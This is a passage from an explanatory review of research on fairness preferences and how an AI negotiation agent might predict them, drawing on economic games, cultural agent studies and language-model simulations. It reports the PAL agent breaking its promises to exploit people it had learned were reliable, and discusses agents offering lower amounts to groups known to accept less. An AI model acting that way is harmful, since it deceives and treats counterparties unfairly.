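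### Making the game more like the setting

The London games lacked almost all the features of the situations they were meant to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether adding some of these features would improve prediction. They recruited 440 people and ran four versions of the dictator game, each with one more feature of a real request for charity.

A few days later, participants came back for an unrelated task, collected €15 and walked through a university square where a woman was raising money for a different charity from the one in the games. Some weeks later, they received an email with a link to volunteering opportunities, and the researchers recorded how much interest they showed.

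| Version of the game | Gave nothing | Average gift | Correlation with later donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 25% | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Share €5 with a charity | 15% | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earn the €5 first | 47% | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earn it, then meet a collector in person | 40% | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

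Having people earn the money made the largest difference. The effect of meeting a collector was small enough to be due to chance. Control groups who had played none of the games gave similar amounts in the square, so playing the games doesn't seem to have changed how people behaved there.

These results support Levitt and List's claim that context matters, and Camerer's claim that laboratory results generalise when the experiment closely matches the setting. They give less support to the idea that scrutiny makes people generous. Participants knew they were in an experiment in all four versions, but once they had earned the money, 40 to 47 per cent gave nothing, compared with 45 to 59 per cent of each group in the square. So much of the extra generosity in the second version probably came from the money being unearned.

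A correlation of 0.65 is very high for this kind of research, but the last version of the game closely resembled what happened in the square. In both, a woman with a collection bucket asked participants for a donation just after they had been paid. The game became better at predicting donations but no better at predicting interest in volunteering. It could hardly have predicted both, since the correlation between them was only 0.02.

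Wang and Navarro-Martinez still see a use for games without context. They cite other work in which such games predicted particular acts poorly but correlated fairly well with measures that combined many acts. An agent that will handle many kinds of decisions for Ana could therefore learn something from her choices in several of these games. For her negotiation with Ben, it would probably learn more from a few of her decisions about dividing pay for joint work.

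### Reweighting a sample to match a population

Researchers can correct some of the gap between participants and a population without a new experiment. They usually do this by reweighting, which gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample and less to groups that are overrepresented.

The numbers in this example are invented. Students make up 80 per cent of an experiment's participants but only 10 per cent of the population the agent will deal with. Students refuse an offer of 30 per cent of the sum 30 per cent of the time, and everyone else refuses it 50 per cent of the time. The refusal rate in the sample is

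0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 50% = 34%

To estimate the rate in the population, the agent keeps each group's refusal rate and replaces the sample shares with the population shares:

0.1 · 30% + 0.9 · 50% = 48%

An agent that used the raw figure would expect an offer of $300 to earn Ana $462 on average (0.66 · 700). With the reweighted figure, it would expect $364.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the experiment had 200 participants, only 40 of them were not students, and the new estimate depends almost entirely on those 40. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 27 to 41 per cent for the raw rate and from about 34 to 62 per cent for the reweighted rate. If the sample had included only students, the agent could not have made the correction.

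Reweighting works if, within each group, participants behave like non-participants. It can fail when the two differ in ways that nobody recorded. Suppose that only a third of non-students would volunteer for an experiment, and that these volunteers refuse half the time while the other two thirds refuse 20 per cent of the time. The true rate among non-students is then 30 per cent, the same as among students, so the rate in the whole population is also 30 per cent. Reweighting moved the estimate further from this rate, from 34 to 48 per cent, and the agent could not have detected the error from its data.

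Reweighting the sample also fails when the setting changes everyone's behaviour. Suppose students in an experiment refuse 30 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent, but both groups refuse half as often when the money is pay they need rather than a windfall from an experimenter. Students would then refuse 15 per cent of the time and others 25 per cent. If students are a tenth of the population, the overall rate would be 24 per cent. No choice of weights could produce that rate from the experimental results, because a weighted average of 30 and 50 per cent can't be below 30. To correct the estimate, the agent would need to know how the setting affects refusals, and it can't learn that from an experiment run in only one setting.

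The charity experiments suggest that the second problem is often more serious. The same pool of students gave very different amounts depending on who received the money and whether they had earned it, so reweighting the students by age or education would not have reconciled the results from different versions of the game.

### A negotiation unlike any of the experiments

Suppose the agent has to negotiate over something unlike any existing experiment, such as which of two designers may show a joint project in her portfolio. The right to show it isn't earned in proportion to hours worked and can't easily be split in half. Ben may also respond differently because the offer comes from an AI agent, which a later section discusses. The agent can still start from the closest experiment, but it should be much less certain than that experiment's sample size suggests.

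How much less depends on how widely behaviour varies from one setting to another. If p is the refusal rate in the experiment and d is the standard deviation of refusal rates across settings, the experiment is worth about

n = p · (1 − p) / d² − 1

responses from the agent's own setting. (This assumes that the agent describes its uncertainty with a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown rate.) With a refusal rate of 48 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, both invented, n is about 10. That is true even if thousands of people took part, because a larger sample only makes the agent more certain about the setting of the experiment. Its estimate for its own setting is still 48 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 77 per cent.

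If Ana wants the highest expected return from a single offer, only the average matters, not the width of this range. The width does affect how quickly the agent should revise its estimate. Suppose people in the agent's own setting refuse one of ten similar offers. Counting the experiment as ten responses gives a new estimated refusal rate of (4.8 + 1)/20, or 29 per cent. Treating all 200 participants as if they came from the agent's own setting would give (96 + 1)/210, or 46 per cent, which is close to the original 48 per cent.

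The obvious source of such responses is records of earlier deals in the same line of work, but these are likely to have the same gap that Andersen and colleagues found in earlier experiments. If designers nearly always propose a nearly even division, their records will show that people accept such divisions but contain very little evidence of what people would refuse.

To find out, the agent would have to make some less generous offers itself. It could begin with minor matters, where a refusal does little harm, although people who refuse a poor offer over something small might accept one when more is at stake. Ana should also have a say, since Ben will assume the offers come from her.

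## Agents that learn from people of different cultures

An agent that has no record of Ben's earlier deals could learn from people who resemble him, such as those from his culture. Researchers have built such agents for a cooking game, Colored Trails and the ultimatum game, though some of these agents learned nothing about fairness.

### Helping the other cook

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, propose that an AI system should learn values as a child does, by watching the people around it. They recruited 300 US adults online, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

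Participants played three one-minute rounds of a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen and score 10 points for each onion soup they deliver. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further. The left cook can leave an onion on a counter between the two halves for the other to take, but this leaves less time to make soup. Participants began on the left, and the cook on the right was a bot that they believed was another player. The bot called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

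In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The difference is statistically significant, but people within each group varied widely. The published averages and standard deviations imply that group membership explains only about 4 per cent of the variation.

Recent experience seems to have mattered about as much. In the second round, participants played on the right, and the bot passed onions to a randomly chosen half of them. Back on the left in the third round, those who had received onions gave about twice as many per soup as they had in the first. The others' giving hardly changed.

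The gap between the groups may reflect gender as well as culture. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino ones, and Oliveira and colleagues say that gender may also influence helping. Everyone received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so helping lost them points but no money.

The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to train one agent on each group's first-round behaviour. Both agents learned to value onions in their own pot. With that value set to 1, the agent trained on Latino participants valued the other cook having an onion at 0.27, and the agent trained on White participants at 0.08.

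These numbers measure a willingness to help. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the rewards may also capture fairness, since the cook on the right has an unfair disadvantage. But the program's description of the game covered only the agent's position and where the onions were, not the scores, so the program couldn't distinguish someone who would help anybody from someone who would stop once the other cook had caught up.

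### The same values in a new situation

The agents next played in six new kitchens, where handing over an onion took more or less time than before. The agent trained on Latino participants put a higher relative value on sharing in all six.

A harder test replaced onions with money. The agent starts with 5 units and another player with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have random expenses and the agent can give away 1 unit. The agent also has a higher income. The researchers changed "the other cook has an onion" to "the other player has money" by hand and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often.

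An agent that puts more value on the other player having money should donate more, so this result mainly shows that the learned values can be reused. No people played the donation game, and Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that Latino and White participants might not differ in it the way the agents did. If they don't, the agents would be culturally misaligned. This is worth checking because the Royal Holloway students' choices in one game often didn't predict their choices in another.

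In a University of Washington press release (2025), Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. According to the release, the method still needs testing in real-world settings, with more groups and with competing values.

### Agents adapted to countries

*A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2012) presents PAL, an agent built for a version of Colored Trails in which players can break their promises. After each agreement, both players choose at the same time which chips to send. A player's reliability is the score her partner would have with the chips she sent, divided by the score he would have with the chips she promised.

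PAL used earlier games from each country to predict whether people would accept an offer and how fully they would keep a promise. It then played one game each with 48 students in Lebanon, 63 in Israel and 46 in the United States, and updated its estimate of each student's reliability during the game.

| Country | People's reliability in earlier games | People's reliability with PAL | PAL's reliability | PAL's average score | People's average score |
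|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 133 | 95 |
| Israel | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 153 | 98 |
| United States | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 193 | 76 |

PAL outscored people in all three countries. It had learned when they would keep their word and took advantage of this, but it had not learned what they considered fair. In one game in Lebanon, PAL honoured its first agreement with a student. In the second, the student promised PAL the chips it needed to reach the goal. PAL sent nothing in return, because it had learned that people in Lebanon were reliable, and the student sent everything promised. Ana might not want a delegate that treated Ben this way, even if it earned her more.

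The American students were twice as reliable with PAL as data from the earlier games suggested, and more reliable than the Israelis. In games where the person could already reach the goal without help, American reliability was 0.69, compared with 0.1 in the earlier data. Haim and colleagues attribute people's high reliability in such games to reciprocity, since PAL kept more of its promises when it needed the other player's chips. The Americans' reliability therefore depended partly on their partner, not just on their nationality.

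*An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) tested an agent that started with no data about a country and adapted only to the person it was negotiating with. It outscored people in the United States, but in Lebanon it was so reliable that people took advantage of it. PAL, which used country data, did better in Lebanon, but it also planned its moves differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data helped.

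Nouri, Georgila and Traum, in *A Cultural Decision-Making Model for Negotiation based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to learning fairness preferences. Their model of the ultimatum game has weights for a player's own gain, the other player's gain, how the two compare, and the smaller of the two. They estimated the weights from the published results of Roth and colleagues' experiments in the United States, Japan, Israel and Yugoslavia. They had only the distributions of offers and responses, so they simulated players whose offers and responses followed those distributions.

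In all four countries, the learned weights reproduced both offers and responses better than random weights or a model that gives weight only to its own money. The evidence that the weights are specific to a country is much weaker. Nouri and colleagues report that the model trained on a country usually fits that country's data best, but their figures show this in only three of eight cases. The American responder model was the best match for responders in every country, and the American proposer model was the worst of the four at matching American proposers.

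In another test, they gave each country's weights to agents that then learned to play in the other countries. A country's own weights always did at least as well as the imported ones, which seems to support the idea of national differences. But some imported weights fitted far worse than random ones. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, American weights scored 14.94 for Japanese responders, while random weights scored 0.64. Real differences in values are unlikely to explain this, because the original American responder model had matched the Japanese data closely, at 0.13, so the weights may partly reflect quirks of the training.

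### How much a country reveals about a person

An agent can infer little about Ben from even a reliable national average if people in his country differ widely. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries. They chose questions that had predicted behaviour in paid experiments. The questions included how much of an unexpected €1,000 people would donate and how expensive a present they would give a stranger who had helped them when they were lost.

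Differences between countries account for 12.3 per cent of the variation in altruism, 12.0 per cent in willingness to return favours, 8.2 per cent in trust and 7.0 per cent in willingness to punish unfair treatment. The remaining 88 to 93 per cent is variation among people in the same country. Yet about 80 per cent of pairs of countries differ significantly in altruism, because samples of about 1,000 people are large enough to detect small differences between averages. Knowing Ben's country would shrink the standard deviation of the agent's prediction of his altruism by only about 6 per cent (1 − √0.877).

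Countries probably matter somewhat more than these shares suggest, because random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries. The survey also didn't measure inequality aversion or views about luck, and the 60-country experiment found large differences between countries in how much inequality people accept when it results from luck.

### Combining a group average with a person's choices

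The agent doesn't have to choose between Ben's group and Ben's own behaviour. Suppose each choice he makes gives a noisy reading of his alpha. Let t be the standard deviation of alpha among people in his group, and s the standard deviation of the error in one reading. After n choices, the agent should average the group's mean and the mean of Ben's readings, with this weight on Ben's readings:

weight = n · t² / (n · t² + s²)

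The group mean estimates a member's alpha with a typical squared error of t², and the mean of n readings from that member estimates it with a typical squared error of s²/n. The formula gives more weight to the more accurate estimate. To illustrate with invented values, let t be 0.3 and s be 0.6. The table shows the agent's estimate of Ben's alpha for two possible group averages when his own readings average 0.2.

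| Choices seen | Weight on Ben's choices | Estimate if group average is 0.8 | Estimate if group average is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

After two people from different groups made the same four choices, the agent would still estimate their alphas at 0.5 and 0.3. Using the threshold formula, it would expect the first person to refuse anything below $250 of the $1,000 bonus and the second to accept $188.

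By the same reasoning, if a share b of the variation in alpha lies between countries, learning Ben's country is as informative as observing b · s²/t² of his choices. That is about half a choice with these values of s and t and a b of 12.3 per cent, the share that Falk and colleagues found for altruism. It would be about 1.4 choices among the small-scale populations in Henrich's second round, where 34 per cent of the variation in acceptance thresholds lay between populations. Knowing Ben's country therefore adds little when the agent can ask him even one or two good questions.

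The formula assumes that the group average comes from a situation like the present one, which was not true of PAL's American data. If the agent doubts that the average applies, it should use a larger t. Doubling t to 0.6 raises the weight on Ben's first choice from 0.2 to 0.5.

### Whether the agent should use a person's group

Group averages are easiest to justify in a negotiation like the original bonus, where the agent has seen none of Ben's choices. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014), in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, argue that a society's norms can stand in for an individual's preferences when the agent knows nothing else about that person. An agent that ignores Ben's group still needs a prior, and most of the available priors come from another group, students in rich countries.

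But the group data have to come from actual behaviour. Nouri and colleagues also set the weights by hand, using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's national culture scores and their own intuitions, and the results were not always realistic.

One objection is that, even with better data, people from groups known to accept less would get worse offers. *Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation* reports that Indian participants negotiating with an agent accepted offers markedly more often than Americans did. An agent designed only to maximise Ana's income could use such a finding to offer Indian counterparts less.

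Suppose 80 per cent of one group would accept $250 of the bonus and 95 per cent would accept $400, while in another group the figures are 50 and 90 per cent. With the first group, Ana can expect to keep $600 on average if she offers $250 and $570 if she offers $400. With the second, she can expect $375 and $540. The agent therefore offers $250 to everyone in the first group, including the people who would refuse it, and $400 to everyone in the second. Most of the first group would accept, which could look like evidence that they think $250 is fair. Offering everyone $400 would cost Ana an average of $30 per deal with the first group, and she might gladly pay that to avoid treating people differently because of where they come from.

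Oliveira and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns from a group may learn its prejudices, and that someone could use an agent that imitates a person's culture to gain that person's trust. They suggest filtering what such agents learn and do. This might catch open discrimination, but a lower offer based on an accurate group average would be harder to catch.

A developer can't avoid the problem just by withholding group data, because language models already respond to a person's country. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, gave six models situations where a local norm conflicts with a personal preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for age and 0.7 per cent for gender. The models favoured the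 norm more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings, and the preference more often in Western and Latin American ones. Mistral's model nearly always followed the norm, even when both people in the story preferred not to.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. The country where the scene took place predicted their answers better than the country they came from. So where a deal takes place may matter more for a delegate than Ben's nationality.

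Participants agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own country. This may be because they know how varied its customs are, while outsiders rely on simpler ideas about it. An agent that learned about a country mainly from outsiders would then be too confident about the people who live there. Telling the models to answer as someone of a given country, age and gender did not reliably make their answers more like those of real people.

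These situations mostly involved etiquette, offered only two options, and used preferences written by a language model, so they can't show how Ben would divide a bonus. But they suggest that an agent should keep its estimate of what is customary separate from its estimate of what a person wants. Knowing that equal splits are customary where Ana works could help the agent avoid an offer that others would find rude, but the agent would have to ask Ana to learn whether she wants an equal split.

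## Language models as predictors of people's fairness preferences

Many AI agents now run on language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Such an agent might be able to use its model to estimate what Ben would accept without any data on him. The model could do this by playing Ben's part and making the choice itself, or by predicting what people choose. These are different abilities, so a model that divides money strangely could still predict people accurately, just as a generous person may know that strangers are less generous.

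### How models divide money themselves

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They told each model whether it was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. They repeated each combination 50 times. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

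| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept | Advice for splitting $1,000 with a person | Expected income from that advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 62% | 47% | offer 60% | $400 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 68% | 36% | offer 55% | $450 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 44% | 10% | offer 23% | $230 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B (2025) | 33% | 16% | offer 47% | $530 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 23% | 12% | offer 4% | $290 |
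| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 8% | 0.2% | offer 5% | $290 |

The averages cover all stakes and opponents. The advice is based on Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, which fit Mistral and GPT-5 mini poorly. The incomes depend on the assumption that responders follow Fehr and Schmidt's four types. No model's advice would earn Ana the $600 she could expect from offering one third.

The models' answers varied greatly with the stakes and the role they were given. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 per cent when it advised a person.

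Two models offered more than half on average. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite causes this, but they didn't test the idea. The models may instead be overestimating what the responder demands. Many of the models' stated reasons describe refusal as the main danger, and Mistral once advised a person to offer $9 of $10 to make acceptance more likely. However, the stated reasons may not be what produced the offers.

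Other researchers have estimated alpha and beta for language models. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models split money equally in dictator-style games, and that their estimated inequality aversion was higher than is typical for people. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that models had a higher beta than people but a lower alpha. It inferred beta from ultimatum offers, which may also reflect the risk of refusal, so the dictator-style evidence is more convincing.

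Comparisons of actual choices give similar results. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46 per cent in the dictator game, compared with about 28 per cent for people. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with people. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did as dictators, and all but DeepSeek accepted less as responders.

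Models don't always favour equality. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave people and models allocation problems in which an equal division could conflict with efficiency. In one problem, people chose the equal division more often than any other, 32.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. An even split in a dictator game leaves the total unchanged, so a model that splits evenly there may still choose an unequal division when equality would reduce efficiency.

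### Why an agent shouldn't assume people are like its model

Suppose Ana's delegate assumes that Ben has the same acceptance threshold as its model. If the model is GPT-5 mini, the delegate might offer him $10, which 70 per cent of Fehr and Schmidt's responders would refuse. If the model is Mistral, the delegate would offer about $470, and Ana would keep $530 when she could have expected $600 from a lower offer. The delegate could also misjudge Ana by inferring that she wants to give away nearly half because its model does so in the dictator game.

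Many models also fail to distinguish generosity from caution. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models, and only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. People typically offer considerably more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse. Some of the other five models may have offered half in both games, but an agent couldn't learn from those offers how people respond to the threat of refusal.

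Asking the model for a prediction makes more sense. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) did this with GPT-4, using dictator games that had the same payoffs but described the choice with different verbs. The share of people who chose the altruistic option ranged from 5 per cent when the verb was "boost" to 29 per cent when it was "steal". GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would make people more altruistic, but not that "boost" would make them less altruistic.

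### Building simulated people from a theory

Researchers can also instruct a model to act like a particular kind of person, and adjust the instructions until a group of simulated people matches real ones. But the instructions may fit only the game used to write them. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a model told to offer between $6 and $9 at random. This instruction might match people's behavior perfectly in a $20 dictator game, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" could work with either amount.

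Manning and Horton therefore take the instructions from a theory and test them on games other than those used to fit them. For social preferences, they worked as follows:

1. They wrote an instruction with three traits from Charness and Rabin's work: concern for the total payoff, self-interest and inequality aversion. Each trait has a score from 1 to 10.
2. They gave three copies of GPT-4o different scores and had them play six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games.
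3. A search program tried 20 sets of scores and kept the set whose choices were closest to people's.
4. They tested the three simulated people, with the same scores, on different games.

They measured the fit with the mean absolute error,

error = (1 / G) · Σ |p_g − q_g|

where G is the number of games, p_g is the share of people who chose the first option in game g, and q_g is the share of simulated people who did. An error of 0.2 means that the prediction was wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

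As a check, they repeated the procedure with three irrelevant traits: fondness for the television series *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. If these traits had also worked, it would have shown that the theory contributed nothing.

| Games | Plain GPT-4o | Irrelevant traits | Traits from the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for fitting | 0.42 | no better | 0.20 |
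| 20 two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | about the same | 0.17 |
| 20 two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | slightly better | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.264 | 0.206 |

The last row is the most important because Manning and Horton designed those games themselves and registered their predictions before collecting any data. They recruited 494 people online, and each made three choices. In one game, a player could take $1.00 and give the other two players 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and give them $1.00 each.

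The theory-based agents' error was about a fifth lower than plain GPT-4o's. They did at least as well as both alternatives in five of the eight games. In the other three, at least one alternative was closer to people's choices, though Manning and Horton say the differences were not large.

The improvement was much smaller in the new games than in the published ones, where the traits cut the error by roughly half or more. A forecast of 50 per cent for every game might have done better than the theory-based agents, because people divided fairly evenly between the two options in seven of the eight new games. That forecast would have been wrong by 50 points in the eighth game, where everyone chose the same option, but it would have beaten the agents overall if the shares in the other seven differed from 50 per cent by less than about 16 points on average. Manning and Horton don't report this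 comparison for the allocation games.

An error of 0.206 is also large for someone making an offer. Under Fehr and Schmidt's four types, 90 per cent of people accept $333 of the $1,000 bonus and everyone accepts $444. The lower offer earns Ana more only if at least 83 per cent accept it. A prediction 20 points too low would therefore lead the agent to choose $444, the wrong offer.

The fitted scores don't usefully describe people either. One simulated person scored 10 for both self-interest and inequality aversion, and 7 for concern for the total. Another scored 3 or less on everything. These scores made GPT-4o's choices resemble people's, but many other instructions could have had the same effect, and a different model would probably need different scores.

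Manning and Horton tested the method on a larger scale, but in games about outguessing an opponent. They defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 of them. On average, their theory-based agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did, and 1.22 times that of random guessing. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole family. A developer could test a delegate the same way, by listing the kinds of negotiation it will face and collecting people's responses in a random selection of them.

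### Matching the typical answer but not the variation

People disagreed in most of these games, while plain GPT-4o favoured the same option nearly every time. Some common tests of whether a model is humanlike don't penalise this lack of variation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews work by Mei and colleagues in which a model counts as humanlike if its answers are more probable among people than those of a randomly chosen person. A model that always gives the most popular answer does very well on this test.

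For example, 60 per cent of Fehr and Schmidt's responders would accept an offer of $300. A model that always predicts acceptance would match a randomly chosen responder's choice 60 per cent of the time, while two randomly chosen responders would make the same choice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model would predict Ben's choice better than another person's choice would, but it would miss every refusal.

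According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4's choices between pairs of life stories predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did. That is useful if an agent has to guess what most people would like, but it doesn't show that the model can tell how one person's preferences differ from another's.

Giving models different personalities makes their offers vary more, but not necessarily in the way people's offers do. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open models personalities at five levels of selfishness and compared them with 4,166 people. Proposers chose between splitting €40 evenly and keeping €32 of it. The models offered an even split 91 per cent of the time at the least selfish level and 17 per cent at the most selfish. More selfish people also made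 fewer even offers, but the models' offers changed 34 per cent more steeply with selfishness.

The models were much worse at imitating refusals than offers. More selfish people were less likely to accept €8 of the €40, but the models accepted it 75 to 92 per cent of the time, and the selfishness of the simulated person made little or no difference. Ferraz and colleagues describe selfish people as both more and less likely to accept, but their odds ratio of 0.40 means they were less likely to. A delegate that relied on these simulated people might roughly predict what a selfish Ben would offer, but not that he would be more likely to refuse.

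### Differences between countries

A model could understate differences between countries by giving nearly the same answer for everyone, or exaggerate them by stereotyping the people in each one. The overreaction to personality instructions suggests that exaggeration is a real risk, particularly because most of the variation in preferences such as altruism is within countries.

The evidence from fairness games is thin. Capra, Gonzalez-Bonorino and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, had models play the dictator and ultimatum games as members of non-WEIRD populations. They report that the simulated groups differed from one another and, where human data existed, qualitatively resembled the real groups. This suggests that models don't erase all differences between groups. But a qualitative resemblance may mean only that the models ranked the groups correctly, and the agent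 needs to know how many people would refuse $100. The models' training data may also have included the published results for some of these societies.

Checking whether a model predicts the differences between countries is a better test of flattening than measuring its average error across them. In the nine small-scale societies listed earlier, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A model that answered 39 per cent for all of them would miss every difference, yet be wrong by only 8 percentage points on average. The 60-country experiment provides a good test because Chinese and Norwegian spectators differed far more over inequality due to luck than over inequality due to performance. A model that had learned only that Norwegians like equality would get the comparison over performance wrong.

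Borah and colleagues' results on etiquette also give little reason to trust a simple instruction to answer as someone from a particular country.

### Famous games and small changes in wording

Language models' training data almost certainly covers the ultimatum game, so a model that reproduces the usual results may be repeating them from that data. Manning and Horton invented new games because, they say, no existing model allows a strict separation between training data and test data. However, training on published results doesn't guarantee a good match. GPT-4o did badly on Charness and Rabin's games even though the results had been public for two decades.

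A model may also have learned the textbook solution better than the experimental evidence. In one explanation, GPT-5 mini recommended offering 1 per cent because a rational responder should accept any positive amount. The experiments suggest that most people would refuse such an offer.

A further problem is that small changes in the question can change a model's answers. Cook and colleagues found that hiding the social context of a choice moved models towards maximising their own payoff. In research described in Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test*, models' answers in a number-guessing game changed with the language of the instructions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied five features of the set-up at once, including model size, randomness and wording. All but one affected how well the models' choices matched the full range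 of people's choices. People's answers also depend on wording, as Telle and Tjøtta's spectators showed, but to predict them, a model would have to change its answers in the same way.

Even a careful measurement of a model's preferences may not predict its behavior in other situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that preferences estimated from standard questions did not consistently predict how models played in social dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma did help predict play in the others.

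### Remedies, and how far to rely on a simulation

Several groups have tried to correct the models. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gives simulated people traits drawn from a survey of real people's behavioural biases, so their variety comes from data rather than the model. But the model still has to turn each trait into the right choice, which the models in Ferraz's experiment failed to do as responders.

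Zhang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that differed between a "generous" and a "selfish" version of Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthened or weakened them to change the model's behaviour. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16 per cent of its money, but it invested 43 per cent when they pushed it towards generosity and 3 per cent when they pushed it towards selfishness. The same adjustment changed its offers in the ultimatum game and the lowest offers it would accept. A developer could use this method to stop a delegate from being more generous than Ana wants, but would still need data from people to know how much to adjust the model.

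Until such methods have passed more tests on new games, an agent should treat a simulation as weak evidence. Suppose simulated people predict that 60 per cent of designers would accept $300, and that such predictions are about as inaccurate as those for the eight new games. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 26 percentage points. By the earlier formula for evidence from a different setting, the simulation is then worth

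0.6 · 0.4 / 0.26² − 1 ≈ 2.6

real responses, however many simulated people the agent creates. If three real designers then refused $300, the agent should lower its estimate from 60 to about 28 per cent. An agent that counted 1,000 simulated answers as if they came from 1,000 people would still expect 60 per cent to accept.

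## People who bargain against AI agents or through them

Even real answers from a thousand designers would not fully show how Ben will respond to an offer from an AI agent. In nearly all experiments so far, people were dealing with another person, or believed they were, but Ben is dealing with Ana's AI agent. He might mind a low offer less because no person decided he was worth only $300, or he might mind it more because Ana left the matter to a machine.

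### What people think a machine may offer or refuse

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people hold AI delegates to different standards, using Krupka and Weber's method for measuring social norms. Participants read about a decision and rate how socially appropriate each possible choice would be, on a four-point scale from −1 to 1. They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly selected choice matches the most common rating, so they have a reason to report what they think other people consider appropriate, even if they privately disagree.

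In the first experiment, a representative UK sample of 1,153 people rated how appropriate eleven ways of splitting £10 were in a dictator game. Half read that a person was dividing the money, and half read that this person had left the decision to a language model. Both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate, but every split that left the recipient with £7 or less got lower ratings when the model made the decision. For the even split, the gap was about 0.2, equivalent to three in ten people lowering their rating by one step. Since even a fair division lost some approval, people may object partly to the delegation itself.

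In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Averaged over all the offers, they considered it more appropriate to refuse a model than a person, but the difference came from offers of more than half. For offers below half, there was no significant difference, so the result doesn't suggest that Ben will turn down more low offers from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou think people object to a delegate that gives away too much of its principal's money. By that standard, a delegate that offered Ben $700 would be treating Ana unfairly.

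A third group in this experiment rated cases where a language model, acting for someone else, refused a person's offer. They considered these refusals about as appropriate as a person's own. Ratings were slightly lower when the model refused the very smallest offers, but those differences were not significant after correcting for testing eleven offers. People seem more willing to let a machine refuse unfair offers than to let it decide how to divide the money.

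People don't always do what they consider appropriate, and the evidence on how they behave is mixed. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people reacted worse to low offers from people than to the same offers from a computer. More recently, Dvorak and colleagues found that responders demand more when a language model makes the offer. Borthakur and colleagues found that they refuse unfavourable offers from an AI more often in repeated games.

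### Bargaining with GPT-5.4 in Osaka

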